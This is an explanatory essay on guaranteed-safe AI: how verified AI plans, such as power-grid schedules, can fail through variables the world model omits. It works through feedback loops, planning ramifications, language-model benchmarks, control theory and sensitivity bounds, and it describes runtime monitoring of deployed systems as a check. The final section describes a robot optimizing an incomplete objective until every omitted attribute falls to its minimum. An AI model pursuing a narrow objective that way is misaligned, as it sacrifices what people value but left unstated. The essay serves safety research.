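# Causal influence of verified AI outputs through variables the world model omits

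## What a verified AI output is and what its guarantee covers

A verified AI output is a plan, design, program, proof or message that comes from an AI system and that a separate procedure, the verifier, has proved safe in a mathematical model of the world. Every such model leaves things out, and once people use the output, it also affects some of those things, such as how closely operators watch their screens, what electricity costs, what the public believes and how other machines behave. Some of these effects are harmless, but others can undo the property the verifier proved or cause harm that nobody had explicitly forbidden.

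Engineers already prove properties of aircraft controllers and operating-system kernels. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of methods for doing the same with powerful AI. They argue that ordinary testing can find unsafe behavior but can't show that none remains. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has since committed £59 million to a research programme on the idea, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the idea among the field's research directions.

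### The three parts of the framework

A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's output affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states, in the variables of that model, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the output against both and produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The simplest guarantee is that the output satisfies the specification in every behavior the model allows.

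Proving physical safety requires a world model. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, points out that a specification about a system's inputs and outputs alone can express some useful properties, such as that small changes to an image won't flip a classifier's answer, but it can't express any kind of physical safety. A proof that a controller will probably not injure anyone needs mathematics that connects the controller's actions to injuries.

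Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version. Their world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. The probabilities handle chance. The set handles ignorance: where modelers can't justify a single distribution they put in several, and the proof has to hold for each (the paper suggests treating human behavior this way). The specification gives every pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, where a policy is the rule by which the AI picks its actions. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. If the number is the worst-case probability of harm, for instance, the guarantee has the form

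P(harm) ≤ p, for every distribution P that the model allows.

Many such guarantees are also conditional. The certificates Dalrymple has in mind typically state that if condition A holds at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies within certain bounds. If A fails in the real world, the certificate is still correct but gives no information about B.

So the proof changes what people have to trust. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the ARIA thesis, Ammann (2026) describes planning tools whose recommendations carry "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model", and expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) similarly observes that when a world model is written as a program, and the accepted program reproduces the declared dynamics exactly, any remaining error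 comes from the specification or from perception, the step that turns the real world into the program's symbols.

The remaining doubt can be quantified in principle. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model should then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 24 hourly steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this is about 97.6 percent. The verifier can't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from what they know about the world and the model.

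### How much the model has to contain

Under the framework's definition, the model should include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification and, "if feasible", overapproximate them conservatively. A sound overapproximation allows every behavior the real system can show, and usually more. Suppose a town's electricity demand tomorrow will be 543 megawatts. A model that allows anything from 500 to 600 is vague but sound, and a plan that is safe across that range is safe at 543. A model that allows only 540 is more precise, but it is wrong because it excludes the actual demand.

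According to the same paper, the model "need not be a 'complete' model of the world". It doesn't have to predict arbitrary properties of the world, and the level of detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system.

These two passages are compatible because of the word "relevant". A model of a power grid can ignore the color of the pylons, but not anything that changes how much current a line carries. Somebody has to decide what is relevant before the verifier starts, and the verifier can't check that decision because it works only with the variables it receives. In the thesis, Dalrymple aims higher than the definition does and wants models of "all the causal pathways by which task-specific AI deployments may cause harm", whether or not a given specification mentions the harm.

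### A verified plan for a power grid

Power dispatch is a convenient example and close to what the programme's directors intend, since both versions of the ARIA thesis list it as a possible application. *RTO in America*, a guide from the US federal energy regulator (FERC), describes the routine in much of the country. A regional grid operator schedules production one day ahead to meet forecast demand, then adjusts to actual conditions during the day, often every 5 to 15 minutes. The schedule has to keep transmission lines within their limits, because an overloaded line is a physical hazard.

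Suppose an AI system writes tomorrow's schedule. The world model contains the map of the network, the limit of every line, the physical laws that determine the flows from production and consumption, and a single demand forecast for each place and hour. The specification requires that no line exceed its limit in any hour, and the verifier proves that the schedule meets it for all 24 hours.

In one district of this imaginary grid, the power plants will produce 1,500 megawatts (MW) at 5 p.m., and according to the forecast, customers will use 540 MW. The other 960 MW will leave the district over a single line with a limit of 1,000 MW. That is 40 MW under the limit, so the proof succeeds.

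Even a very good plan of this kind may save little money if the demand forecast contains significant error, according to Iowa State University lecture notes on day-ahead scheduling. Ordinary forecast error arises regardless of the plan, as when a heat wave changes demand whatever schedule the AI wrote. An *omitted variable*, by contrast, is a feature of the world that the plan can change, but that the model leaves out or treats as unaffected by the plan.

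### Three ways to omit a variable

A world model can be drawn as a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the diagram, and each endogenous variable is computed by an equation from the variables with arrows pointing to it. Dalrymple and colleagues use such diagrams in an appendix to define harm, and explain there what an intervention does. When someone sets a variable by hand, everything downstream of it changes according to the equations and everything upstream stays the same. Carrying out an AI's plan is an intervention, and inside the model it can affect only the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows a modeler has drawn.

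A world model that covers only plants and lines has no variable for how closely the control room staff watch the flows. The staff know that the schedule comes with a proof. Suppose that after some months of proved schedules they check the flows less often. Then a plant elsewhere fails at 4 p.m., the plants in the district raise their output to fill the gap, and the line goes over 1,000 MW. Alert staff would have corrected the overload at the next interval, but now it lasts longer, partly because of the schedule's reputation.

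**The model includes demand but holds it fixed** at 540 MW, whatever the plan. But the schedule determines which plants run, which affects the price, and some customers respond to the price. In Texas, *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (Collins, 2026) gave the board of the state's grid operator, ERCOT, a consultants' assessment that describes cryptocurrency miners cutting their consumption almost instantly when prices spike. Their response was weaker at prices up to about $50 per megawatt-hour and unmistakable above $88. Such loads are substantial. ERCOT's long-term load forecast, the *2025 LTLF Report* (2025), puts large flexible loads on the system at roughly 3,700 MW. If the plan makes power expensive at 5 p.m. and miners in the imaginary district switch off 100 MW of machines, local use drops to 440 MW and 1,060 MW flows toward a line that can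 carry 1,000 MW.

**A missing arrow from the output.** Suppose the engineers learn from this and let demand vary with price. Demand is now endogenous, but the model still has no arrow to it from the published forecast. The forecast is published with the schedule and shows the month's highest demand at 5 p.m. In Texas, some large customers pay transmission charges based on their use during the peak 15-minute interval of each month from June through September of the previous year. At the 2025 rate of $68.55 per kilowatt-year, using no grid power in those four intervals saves about $68,550 per megawatt, so these customers try to predict the peaks and cut back then. On 24 high-load days in summer 2024, according to the assessment that Collins presented, customers reduced demand by 3,509 MW on average in the hour before 5 p.m. and by as much as 4,949 MW, mostly because of these charges. Grid Status,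 in *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*, calls the arrangement an ouroboros, a snake that eats its own tail, because customers try to predict the peaks and then prevent them by cutting back. In the imaginary district, a cut of 60 MW at the announced hour would put 1,020 MW on the line, even with no change in price.

The Texas figures show that large customers act when they expect a peak. They don't show how many would act on an official day-ahead plan, since customers also make their own estimates or buy estimates from advisers.

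A modeler who knows that a model omits a causal link can add it, as ERCOT is doing. In *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, Butler presents a load forecast that accounts for customers' response to expected peaks, and notes "room for further improvements". Sometimes the missing link is between two models that are each adequate alone. Dalrymple gives the example of a lockdown, which belongs in an epidemic model and also changes demand on the power grid, and asks for a modeling language that can join the two models.

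### Feedback effects and outside harm

In all of the grid cases so far, the plan affects attention, prices or expectations, which the model omits or disconnects from the plan. These then change the flow on a line, which is what the specification is about. This is a *feedback effect*, and it can make the proved statement false in reality. The theorem still holds as a conditional, since the line does carry 960 MW if customers use 540 MW at 5 p.m. But the control room acts on the claim that no line will exceed its limit tomorrow, and the feedback can make that claim false.

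Dalrymple and colleagues mention an effect of this kind in their discussion of road tests. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably has a low failure rate on similar roads. But if human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold. The same is true of a proof that assumed the old driving style.

*Outside harm* lies wholly in variables the model omits and never affects the ones it includes, so the proved statement stays true while the harm occurs. An example can be adapted from the one on pricing in FERC's guide. Plant A can supply 600 MW at $50 per megawatt-hour, plant B 300 MW at $100 and plant C 150 MW at $150, and the most expensive plant the operator needs sets the price for all. With demand at 825 MW, A and B suffice and the price is $100. If an AI's schedule holds plant A to 500 MW to protect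 a line, A and B together fall 25 MW short, so plant C has to run and the price for everyone rises to $150. Buyers pay $41,250 more for that hour. Every line is under its limit, as the verifier proved, but a household that can't afford the bill turns off its heating.

The same price jump can both overload a line when miners switch off and empty a household's account. Whether a harm falls outside the guarantee also depends on what people chose to include in the model and the specification. If the engineers add prices to the model and a price ceiling to the specification, the verifier will reject the expensive schedule.

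A model that misses a feedback effect violates the framework's own coverage requirement, because the effect is relevant to the specification. But a model that misses an outside harm may fully satisfy that requirement. Household heating, for example, has no bearing on whether a line exceeds its limit. Only the wider aim in Dalrymple's thesis, to cover every causal pathway to harm, would require the modelers to include such a harm.

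They also differ in how easy they are to notice. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and handing control to a trustworthy backup if any appear. A monitor on the district's line would register 1,060 MW where the model predicted 960, though perhaps only after the overload had begun, but meters on the lines would not detect the cold house.

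## Indirect effects in formal planning models

In the grid example, the schedule sets how much each plant produces, and the model calculates from this how much power each line will carry. The flow on a line is an indirect effect of the schedule. Since the 1960s, AI researchers have studied how a formal model can derive such effects, and their results make it fairly clear which effects a model can and cannot derive.

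### How a planning model describes an action

A planning model describes the world with *fluents*, which are properties that can change, such as whether a switch is closed. A state gives every fluent a value. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, describes actions by laws with two parts. The condition C lists the values that certain fluents must have beforehand, and the direct effect E lists the values that the same fluents have afterwards. Carrying out the action in state S produces the state

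(S \ C) ∪ E,

which is the old state with the condition taken out and the effect put in. Every other fluent keeps its value.

Three classic problems arise from this way of describing actions:

- The *frame problem* is how to express that everything else stays the same without listing it all. With M actions and N properties, a complete list would need almost M × N statements, such as "moving an object doesn't change its color".
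- The *qualification problem* is how to state everything that must be true for an action to succeed. A switch won't close if somebody has glued it open.
- The *ramification problem* is how to derive an action's indirect effects without writing them all into its description.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved the frame problem in this technical form. Their solutions formalize the common sense law of inertia, a default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. This default is convenient, but it also leads a model to hold an omitted variable fixed. The grid model that kept demand at 540 MW under every plan applied the default to a variable that the plan changes.

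### Two switches and a lamp

Thielscher's main example is a circuit with a battery, two switches and a lamp. Its one constraint is that the lamp is on if and only if both switches are closed. At the start, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the lamp is off. Then someone closes switch 1.

The action law changes only switch 1. In the resulting state both switches are closed and the lamp is off, which violates the constraint, so something else has to change. The lamp could go on or switch 2 could jump open, and either would satisfy the constraint. Each repair changes one more fluent, so a preference for the smallest change doesn't choose between them.

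The constraint permits the wrong answer because it does not specify a causal direction. It implies, for example, that if switch 1 is closed and the lamp is off, then switch 2 is open. An electrician who finds the circuit in that state can soundly infer this, but the inference does not show what closing switch 1 will cause.

Thielscher's remedy is to have the modeler also list which fluents can directly influence which others. Here each switch can influence the lamp, and that is the whole list. An automatic procedure then goes through every way of violating the constraint and writes down the changes that would repair the violation, keeping only those that follow a listed influence. For the circuit it produces four *causal relationships*:

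- Closing switch 1 causes the lamp to go on, if switch 2 is closed.
- Closing switch 2 causes the lamp to go on, if switch 1 is closed.
- Opening switch 1 causes the lamp to go off.
- Opening switch 2 causes the lamp to go off.

"Closing switch 1 causes switch 2 to open, if the lamp is off" would also repair a violation, but the procedure discards it because neither switch is listed as an influence on the other.

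The model can now work out what happens:

1. The action law closes switch 1. Both switches are closed, the lamp is off, and a running record of effects contains one entry, "switch 1 closed".
2. A causal relationship applies if its cause is in the record, its condition holds and its result isn't true yet. Only the first of the four qualifies. The lamp goes on, and "lamp on" joins the record.
3. The state now satisfies the constraint and no other relationship applies, so this is the outcome.

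The record is necessary because the same intermediate state can require different repairs. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they can't both stay closed. Closing either one while the other is closed leads to the same impossible state, but the one that was already closed should spring open, and only the record shows which one that was.

A modeler could instead write every indirect effect into the action laws, but the number of laws can grow exponentially. In the small circuit, closing switch 1 would need two laws, one for each position of switch 2. If switch 1 is part of n circuits, each with its own lamp and second switch, toggling it takes one law for every combination of switch positions, or 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws. For 20 lamps, that is about 2.1 million laws, whereas Thielscher's method needs 80 causal relationships, four per lamp. Adding a constraint can also force the modeler to rewrite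 all the action laws, but it leaves the existing causal relationships unchanged.

Modern planning software relies on a similar division of labor. In PDDL, the dominant language for classical planning tasks, actions directly change only "basic" predicates, and a set of axioms computes the "derived" ones from them, as *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic (Extended Version)* (2025) explains. *Automated planning with ontologies under coherence update semantics (Extended Version)* (2025) cites a 2005 result by Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel that, in general, removing derived predicates makes either the task description or the plans grow faster than any polynomial.

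### Other ways to give constraints a direction

Norman McCain and Hudson Turner replaced constraints with one-way rules. A planner may conclude "the lamp is on" from "both switches are closed", but it may not apply the rule in reverse. A state is a possible outcome if it consists of exactly what follows by these rules from the action's direct effects and the unchanged values. Fangzhen Lin instead added an explicit predicate for a fluent being *caused* to take a value, and assumed that as little as possible is caused and that a fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to change.

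Both approaches give the right answer for the simple circuit. Thielscher objects that they leave the modeler to write the causal rules by hand, and that they accept only outcomes with the smallest change. He shows the problem with minimal change by adding a relay and a light detector. Closing switch 1 now completes the lamp's circuit and powers the relay, which pulls switch 2 open. The lamp ends up off, but it may flash first, and the detector stays on once it has registered any light. So the detector may end up on or off. A method that requires minimal change finds only the outcome in which it stays off. A verifier built on such a method would wrongly prove that the detector never goes on, even though the model has a fluent for every component.

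Lin's notation can express a distinction that McCain and Turner's can't. Opening a trapdoor under a turkey kills it, but an alert turkey won't walk onto a trapdoor that is already open. The constraint that no turkey on an open trapdoor is alive therefore produces an indirect effect in the first case and prevents the action in the second. Thielscher's causal relationships can also express this distinction.

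### Deriving indirect effects from an ontology

*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) covers a much richer language, which combines databases of facts with an ontology (a set of definitions and general laws for the terms that the facts use). In one of its examples, a person is cleared to enter a laboratory exactly when that person has training and a pass. Issuing a pass adds only the fact that the person has a pass. If that person already has training, clearance follows by logic, although no action adds it directly.

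In one formal planning model, an action's indirect effects are provably those implied by the updated facts and the ontology together, and no others. A new conclusion can appear only if the action added a fact that wasn't already there. An old conclusion disappears only if the action removed at least one fact from every minimal set of facts that supported it. The modeler doesn't have to list indirect effects or supply causal rules.

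The theorem requires that the ontology stay fixed, that the facts be consistent with it before and after the action, and that the reasoning software correctly answer every question about consistency and implication. If an action adds a fact that contradicts the ontology, the method detects the contradiction but doesn't choose a repair, because the ontology doesn't determine whether to drop the old fact or refuse the action. In Thielscher's circuit, closing switch 1 would produce such a contradiction if the database listed "the lamp is off" as a separate fact. To avoid it, the modeler would have to let the lamp's state be derived from the switches or have the action delete the old fact. Either way, the modeler still supplies the direction of causation, though less explicitly.

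### Effects outside the vocabulary

All of these methods derive changes only in fluents that the modeler has already named. Thielscher acknowledges this limit in a footnote, saying that one cannot expect to derive an effect if nothing in the formalization indicates it. In an example from his introduction, someone toggles a switch and a lamp goes out. In the dark, a person runs into a chair and gets hurt, the chair falls into a television set, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm.

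The circuit model has three fluents and four states that satisfy its constraint. None of these states includes a person, a chair or an alarm. A verifier can correctly prove that the lamp is off after the switch opens, but it can neither prove nor refute "no one gets hurt", because that claim can't be written in the model's language. The injury is an outside harm. If the alarm also cut the building's power, the chain would become a feedback effect, because the lamp would stay dark even with both switches closed.

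Adding the missing fluents and influences would let Thielscher's procedure derive the entire chain, but the hard part is thinking to include the chair in the model. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this difficulty has no general solution because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes him, anything could turn out to be relevant to an action's consequences.

The length of a time step also matters. Thielscher suggests that a single step should cover what happens until someone has a chance to intervene, for instance by catching the chair. By that guideline, an hourly power schedule is too coarse, because a cryptocurrency miner can switch off long before the hour ends.

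### Learned models and their larger vocabularies

People used to write a planning model and its goal together, so the goal usually covered the parts of the model they cared about. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that this no longer holds when software learns the model from data. The person who sets the goal may not know which fluents exist or exactly what they refer to and, never having had to build the model, may not have thought about details such as a vase in the robot's path. If learned models make planning tools popular, more untrained users will expect the software to supply common-sense constraints they left out, such as not injuring people.

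A general-purpose learned model might have a very large vocabulary, including a fluent for a broken vase that no user ever mentioned. Planning software could then detect that a plan breaks the vase, and perhaps find another plan. Planners that minimize side effects already exist. In one example from that work, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal covers only the factory, but because the model has fluents for oil, a planner can find a route on which the truck cleans up a few patches and leaves the animals a way through.

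Researchers wrote the oil fluents into that model by hand, so the example doesn't show that a learned model would contain them. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this and call for learning methods that capture more of an action's effects than its objective requires. I find their worry about missing effects better supported than their hope for such methods, because a method that learns only what a task needs will reproduce the narrow vocabulary of older models, and its users will know that vocabulary less well.

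### How well language models infer indirect effects

Language models have a far larger vocabulary than any handmade planning model, so they might identify effects that modelers overlook, but they did poorly in an early test. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) added ramifications, or indirect effects, to standard planning puzzles. In a world of stacked blocks, for example, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Asked to describe what was true after a sequence of actions, GPT-4o answered none of the ramification questions correctly and o1-preview answered 18.4 percent. GPT-4o often left out the indirect effects even though the prompt stated the rules for them. Both models did much better on true-or-false questions, where guessing scores 50 percent on average. Each combination of category and sequence length had only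 about seven questions or fewer.

Those models are out of date, and newer ones can follow written rules over very long sequences. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested three frontier models on eight standard planning domains, including block-stacking tasks with up to 477 blocks. In two of the domains, all three matched or beat every classical planner. The paper did not test ramifications directly, but its results suggest that a language model can handle them once someone has written down the laws.

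Indirect effects are harder to predict when the rules that produce them are hidden. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a business software system with more than 4,000 rules and 55 automated workflows that the models can't see. One workflow lowers an employee's security clearance when the employee has more than three assets, such as laptops. This triggers another workflow that takes away any asset the employee no longer has clearance for. A model that assigns the fourth asset receives only a message that the assignment succeeded.

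GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude 4.5 models all scored below 30 percent at predicting the database changes that an action would cause. The scoring was strict, and many errors came from confusing a person's name with their database identifier, so the scores probably understate what the models understood. The results on complete tasks are more informative. GPT-5.1 finished 22 percent of the tasks, but only 2 percent without breaking a constraint. When the models could see a log of every database change, including side effects, the share of tasks finished without breaking a constraint rose from 2 to 14 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 4 to 30 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

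Other people's reactions are even harder to model. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, used records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and all the orders take effect together. Given everyone's orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted the next board exactly in 71.4 percent of the phases with little interaction, but in only 10.1 percent of the movement phases, where armies and fleets collide. A board counted as wrong if even one unit was misplaced, but the model placed most units correctly. After training on recorded games, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 30.8 percent in the movement phases.

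Then the researchers withheld the other players' orders, which anyone judging a plan in advance would also lack. In the movement phases, no language model got more than 1.8 percent of the boards exactly right. A simple baseline that followed the law of inertia, carrying out the player's own orders and leaving everything else in place, got 1.9 percent.

*CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests language models in simulated worlds with many agents, found a similar weakness in predicting the size of effects. Most models predicted better than chance whether an intervention would raise or lower a quantity, but nearly all of them predicted the size of the change less accurately than a baseline that assumed no effect. They overestimated some effects and underestimated others, so scaling all their predictions up or down wouldn't correct the errors.

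## How large the effect of an omitted variable can be

A modeler who suspects that a plan will affect something outside the model still has to judge how much the effect matters, which depends mostly on whether it dies out or reinforces itself.

### Responses that cause further responses

Suppose the engineers in the grid example leave more room on the district's line. The plants now produce 1,440 MW at 5 p.m. and the forecast for local use is still 540 MW, so the model sends 900 MW over a line that can carry 1,000 MW, leaving a verified margin of 100 MW.

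The schedule pushes up the price, and miners switch off 40 MW of machines that the model expected to run. The line can take that. But suppose other customers watch the miners and read a sudden drop in their use as a sign that the month's expensive peak has arrived. For every megawatt that goes off they switch off another k megawatts, and further customers react to them in the same way. In total, customers switch off

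40 + 40k + 40k² + … = 40 / (1 − k) MW.

Engineers call k the *loop gain*. At k = 0.5 the total is 80 MW and the proved limit still holds. The limit fails once k exceeds 0.6. At k = 0.7 the total is about 133 MW, and the line is overloaded by the fourth round of reactions. When k is close to 1, a small error in k greatly changes the total, which is 400 MW at k = 0.90 and 800 MW at k = 0.95.

When k is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit, and customers keep reacting until something outside the formula stops them. In this example, they stop when they have no machines left to turn off. Local use can't fall below zero, so the flow can't exceed 1,440 MW, but that bound is too high to be useful for a line rated at 1,000 MW.

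Feedback can also help the plan. If falling demand lowers the price and some customers come back, k is negative. At k = −0.5, the original 40 MW shrinks to about 27 MW. Only measurements of actual markets can show the sign and size of k.

The *small-gain theorem*, which control engineers have used since the 1960s, generalizes this reasoning. The gain of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size, over all the inputs it might receive. If two stable systems feed into each other and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop is stable.

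For an imperfect model, one system is the part the engineer has modeled, with gain g, and the other is everything the model omits, with gain δ. A disturbance of size d can grow to at most d / (1 − gδ) inside the loop, which is the grid formula with gδ in place of k. The engineer needs only an upper limit on δ and doesn't have to know how the omitted part works. If g is 2, the loop is stable for every omitted response with a gain below 0.5. *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications* (Jiang, Teel and Praly, 1994) extended the result to systems whose gain varies with the size of the signal. Such a loop is stable, roughly, if a signal comes back smaller after one trip around it.

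The theorem is conservative because a gain doesn't include the sign or timing of a response, so a product above 1 doesn't prove that anything will go wrong. But the theorem gives no bound if the omitted gain has no known upper limit, or if some part of the modeled system has infinite gain.

### Controllers that were stable only on paper

Infinite gain turned up in a family of adaptive controllers with stability proofs. An adaptive controller compares the output of the machine it controls (the "plant") with that of an ideal reference model, and adjusts its own settings as it runs to reduce the difference. In the late 1970s, several groups proved that such controllers were stable. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the plant's complexity and its exact relative degree, a number that describes how the plant responds to very fast inputs.

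Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed what happens when these assumptions fail slightly, in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The designer's model of the plant was 2/(s + 1), in engineers' notation for linear systems. The simulated plant also contained the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a heavily damped component whose effects fade about 15 times as fast as those of the modeled part.

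The controller had a steady target of 2, and the measured output included an added sine wave of amplitude 0.5. At one frequency (16.1 radians per second), the oscillations grew until the system became unstable. At a lower frequency, the output seemed to settle into a small, regular oscillation, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the system became unstable. Even a constant disturbance eventually made the system unstable.

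The drift comes from the rule by which the controller learns. It changes each setting at a rate equal to a measured signal multiplied by the current error. A ripple in the output enters both, so the rule multiplies one sine wave by another of the same frequency. Unless the two are exactly a quarter-cycle apart, the product has a nonzero average, and the controller keeps adding it up. If the waves have sizes a and c and a lag of φ between them, the setting contains the term

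½ · a · c · cos φ · t,

which grows in proportion to the time t and never stops. A smaller ripple only delays the failure. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving the disturbance makes the failure take about four times as long.

The drift would be harmless in the designer's model, where the plant is stable under any amount of corrective feedback, but the real plant's equation implies that it is stable only up to a fixed feedback gain of about 17. The simulations started at a gain of 0.65, and a gain of 1 would have been enough to match the speed of the reference model.

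The omitted component was small and well behaved, and the infinite gain was in the learning rule that the proofs covered. The small-gain theorem couldn't have helped, because no nonzero bound on the omitted component's gain would bring the product of the two gains below 1. Someone monitoring only the output would also have seen little wrong for a long time.

The fix was to limit how far the settings can move. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that a simple adaptive controller with such a limit keeps all its signals bounded, whatever the target, for a class of omitted dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. Among other things, the loop must remain stable with the omitted dynamics when the setting is at its limit, so the designer still needs to know something about what the model leaves out. The guarantee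 is also weak, because the signals can stay bounded and still exceed a given safety limit. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes robustness to unmodeled dynamics as "considerably more challenging" than robustness to bounded disturbances or to parameters that change over time.

### How small errors add up

Even without a feedback loop, a model that is slightly wrong at every step becomes unreliable over a long plan. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps. If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee weakens only slightly over a day of hourly steps, but over 1,000 steps it falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Keeping it at 99 percent over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000.

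A closely related bound covers guarantees that are themselves probabilities. Suppose that in every state, and for every action, the model's probability for any next outcome is within ε of the true one. Now imagine that the model and the world run side by side and share the same chance events as far as possible:

1. As long as the two agree, they part at the next step with probability at most ε.
2. Over H steps, they therefore part at some point with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which is never more than Hε.
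3. An event can happen in one and not in the other only if they have parted, so its probability differs between them by at most Hε.

If a verifier proves that the probability of an overload over 24 steps is at most 1 percent, and ε is 0.001, the real probability is at most 3.4 percent. Over 1,000 steps, Hε reaches 1, so the bound no longer limits the probability.

Either bound applies to omitted variables only if ε holds for the plan people carry out. A model that keeps demand fixed may have been right 99.9 percent of the time under last year's schedules. But if the new schedule causes a price spike at 5 p.m. and miners always switch off when the price spikes, the model is wrong at 5 p.m. every day, and ε for that step is close to 1. Errors from an omitted response occur where the plan triggers that response, rather than being scattered like errors from ordinary noise.

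Neither bound limits harm outside the model, either. Even if the model predicts the flow on every line perfectly, so that ε is zero, the harm to a household that can't afford the higher price could range from losing ten dollars to freezing.

### How strong an omitted variable has to be

The first 40 MW in the grid example is itself a product of two effects. The schedule raises the price by $50 per megawatt-hour, and miners switch off 0.8 MW for each extra dollar. In general, if one unit of output changes an omitted variable by a, and one unit of that variable changes the outcome by b, then one unit of output changes the outcome by

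a × b.

If either factor is zero, the output has no influence along that path. A longer chain multiplies in more factors, and the effects of separate chains add up. If someone can cap both factors, the effect along that path is at most the product of the caps. One way to limit the first factor is to restrict the number of outputs an AI system can choose from. Unlike the error bounds, this bound also applies to outside harm. In the earlier example, the $41,250 that buyers lost was a price rise of $50 per megawatt-hour multiplied by purchases of 825 megawatt-hours.

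The product is exact only when responses are linear, and real responses often have thresholds, as the Texas miners' response to prices did. An engineer who measured b when prices were low would badly underestimate the effect at $150.

When a and b are unknown, it can still be useful to ask how large they would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. They usually apply it to an omitted variable that is related to both a treatment and an outcome, and so distorts the estimated effect of the treatment. In a linear model, the distortion is again a product of two quantities, the variable's effect on the outcome and its association with the treatment.

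Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett turned this into a single number in 2020, the *robustness value*. It requires only two figures from an ordinary regression, the t-statistic of the estimated effect (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of fitted parameters):

RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom).

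Suppose engineers estimate from past data that announcing a peak reduces demand, with a t-statistic of 4 and 400 degrees of freedom. Then f is 0.2 and the robustness value is about 18 percent. An omitted variable that explains 18 percent of the remaining variation in both the announcements and the demand could account for the entire estimate, but one that explains less than 18 percent of each could not. The engineers can compare that threshold with the variables they measured. If temperature explains 5 percent of each, an omitted variable would have to be far stronger than temperature to account for the estimate.

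We can ask the same question about a verified plan. With a margin of 100 MW and a price rise of $50, miners would have to switch off more than 2 MW per dollar to overload the line by themselves. If they switched off 0.8 MW per dollar, the line would overload only if other customers amplified the response with a loop gain above 0.6. People who know the district can judge whether either figure is plausible, even if they can't estimate it precisely. Unlike in the statistical problem, where the omitted variable typically influences who gets the treatment, here the plan influences the omitted variable, and data from before the plan may show little of that influence.

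The economist Charles Manski developed a more pessimistic method that sets every unknown to its lowest and then its highest possible value. Suppose meters cover 80 percent of a district's customers and show that 10 percent of those cut their use, while nothing is known about the rest. If none of the rest cut their use, the share among all customers is 8 percent, and if all of them did, it is 28 percent. The interval is 20 percentage points wide, which equals the share of customers with missing data. For the average effect of a treatment on a yes-or-no outcome, bounds of this kind always include zero unless the analyst adds assumptions, so they can't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

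For the district, the no-assumptions worst case is a flow of 1,440 MW. A single extra fact can lower it a lot. If only 90 MW of the local load can physically switch off within the hour, the flow can't exceed 990 MW, and the proof holds whatever k is. I think this is often the most practical kind of bound, since equipment ratings are much easier to check than customers' psychology. But it requires an outcome with known limits, and some harms, such as the damage from a false belief that spreads, have no obvious limit.

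### Optimizing a measure that leaves things out

The omitted effects so far have been accidental, but an optimizer can make them systematic, because the best plan by one measure may sacrifice whatever that measure leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this leads to unlimited loss.

In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute tightens it, as if all of them drew on one budget. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes and increases it for as long as it can.

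If the robot converges to a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not yet have converged.

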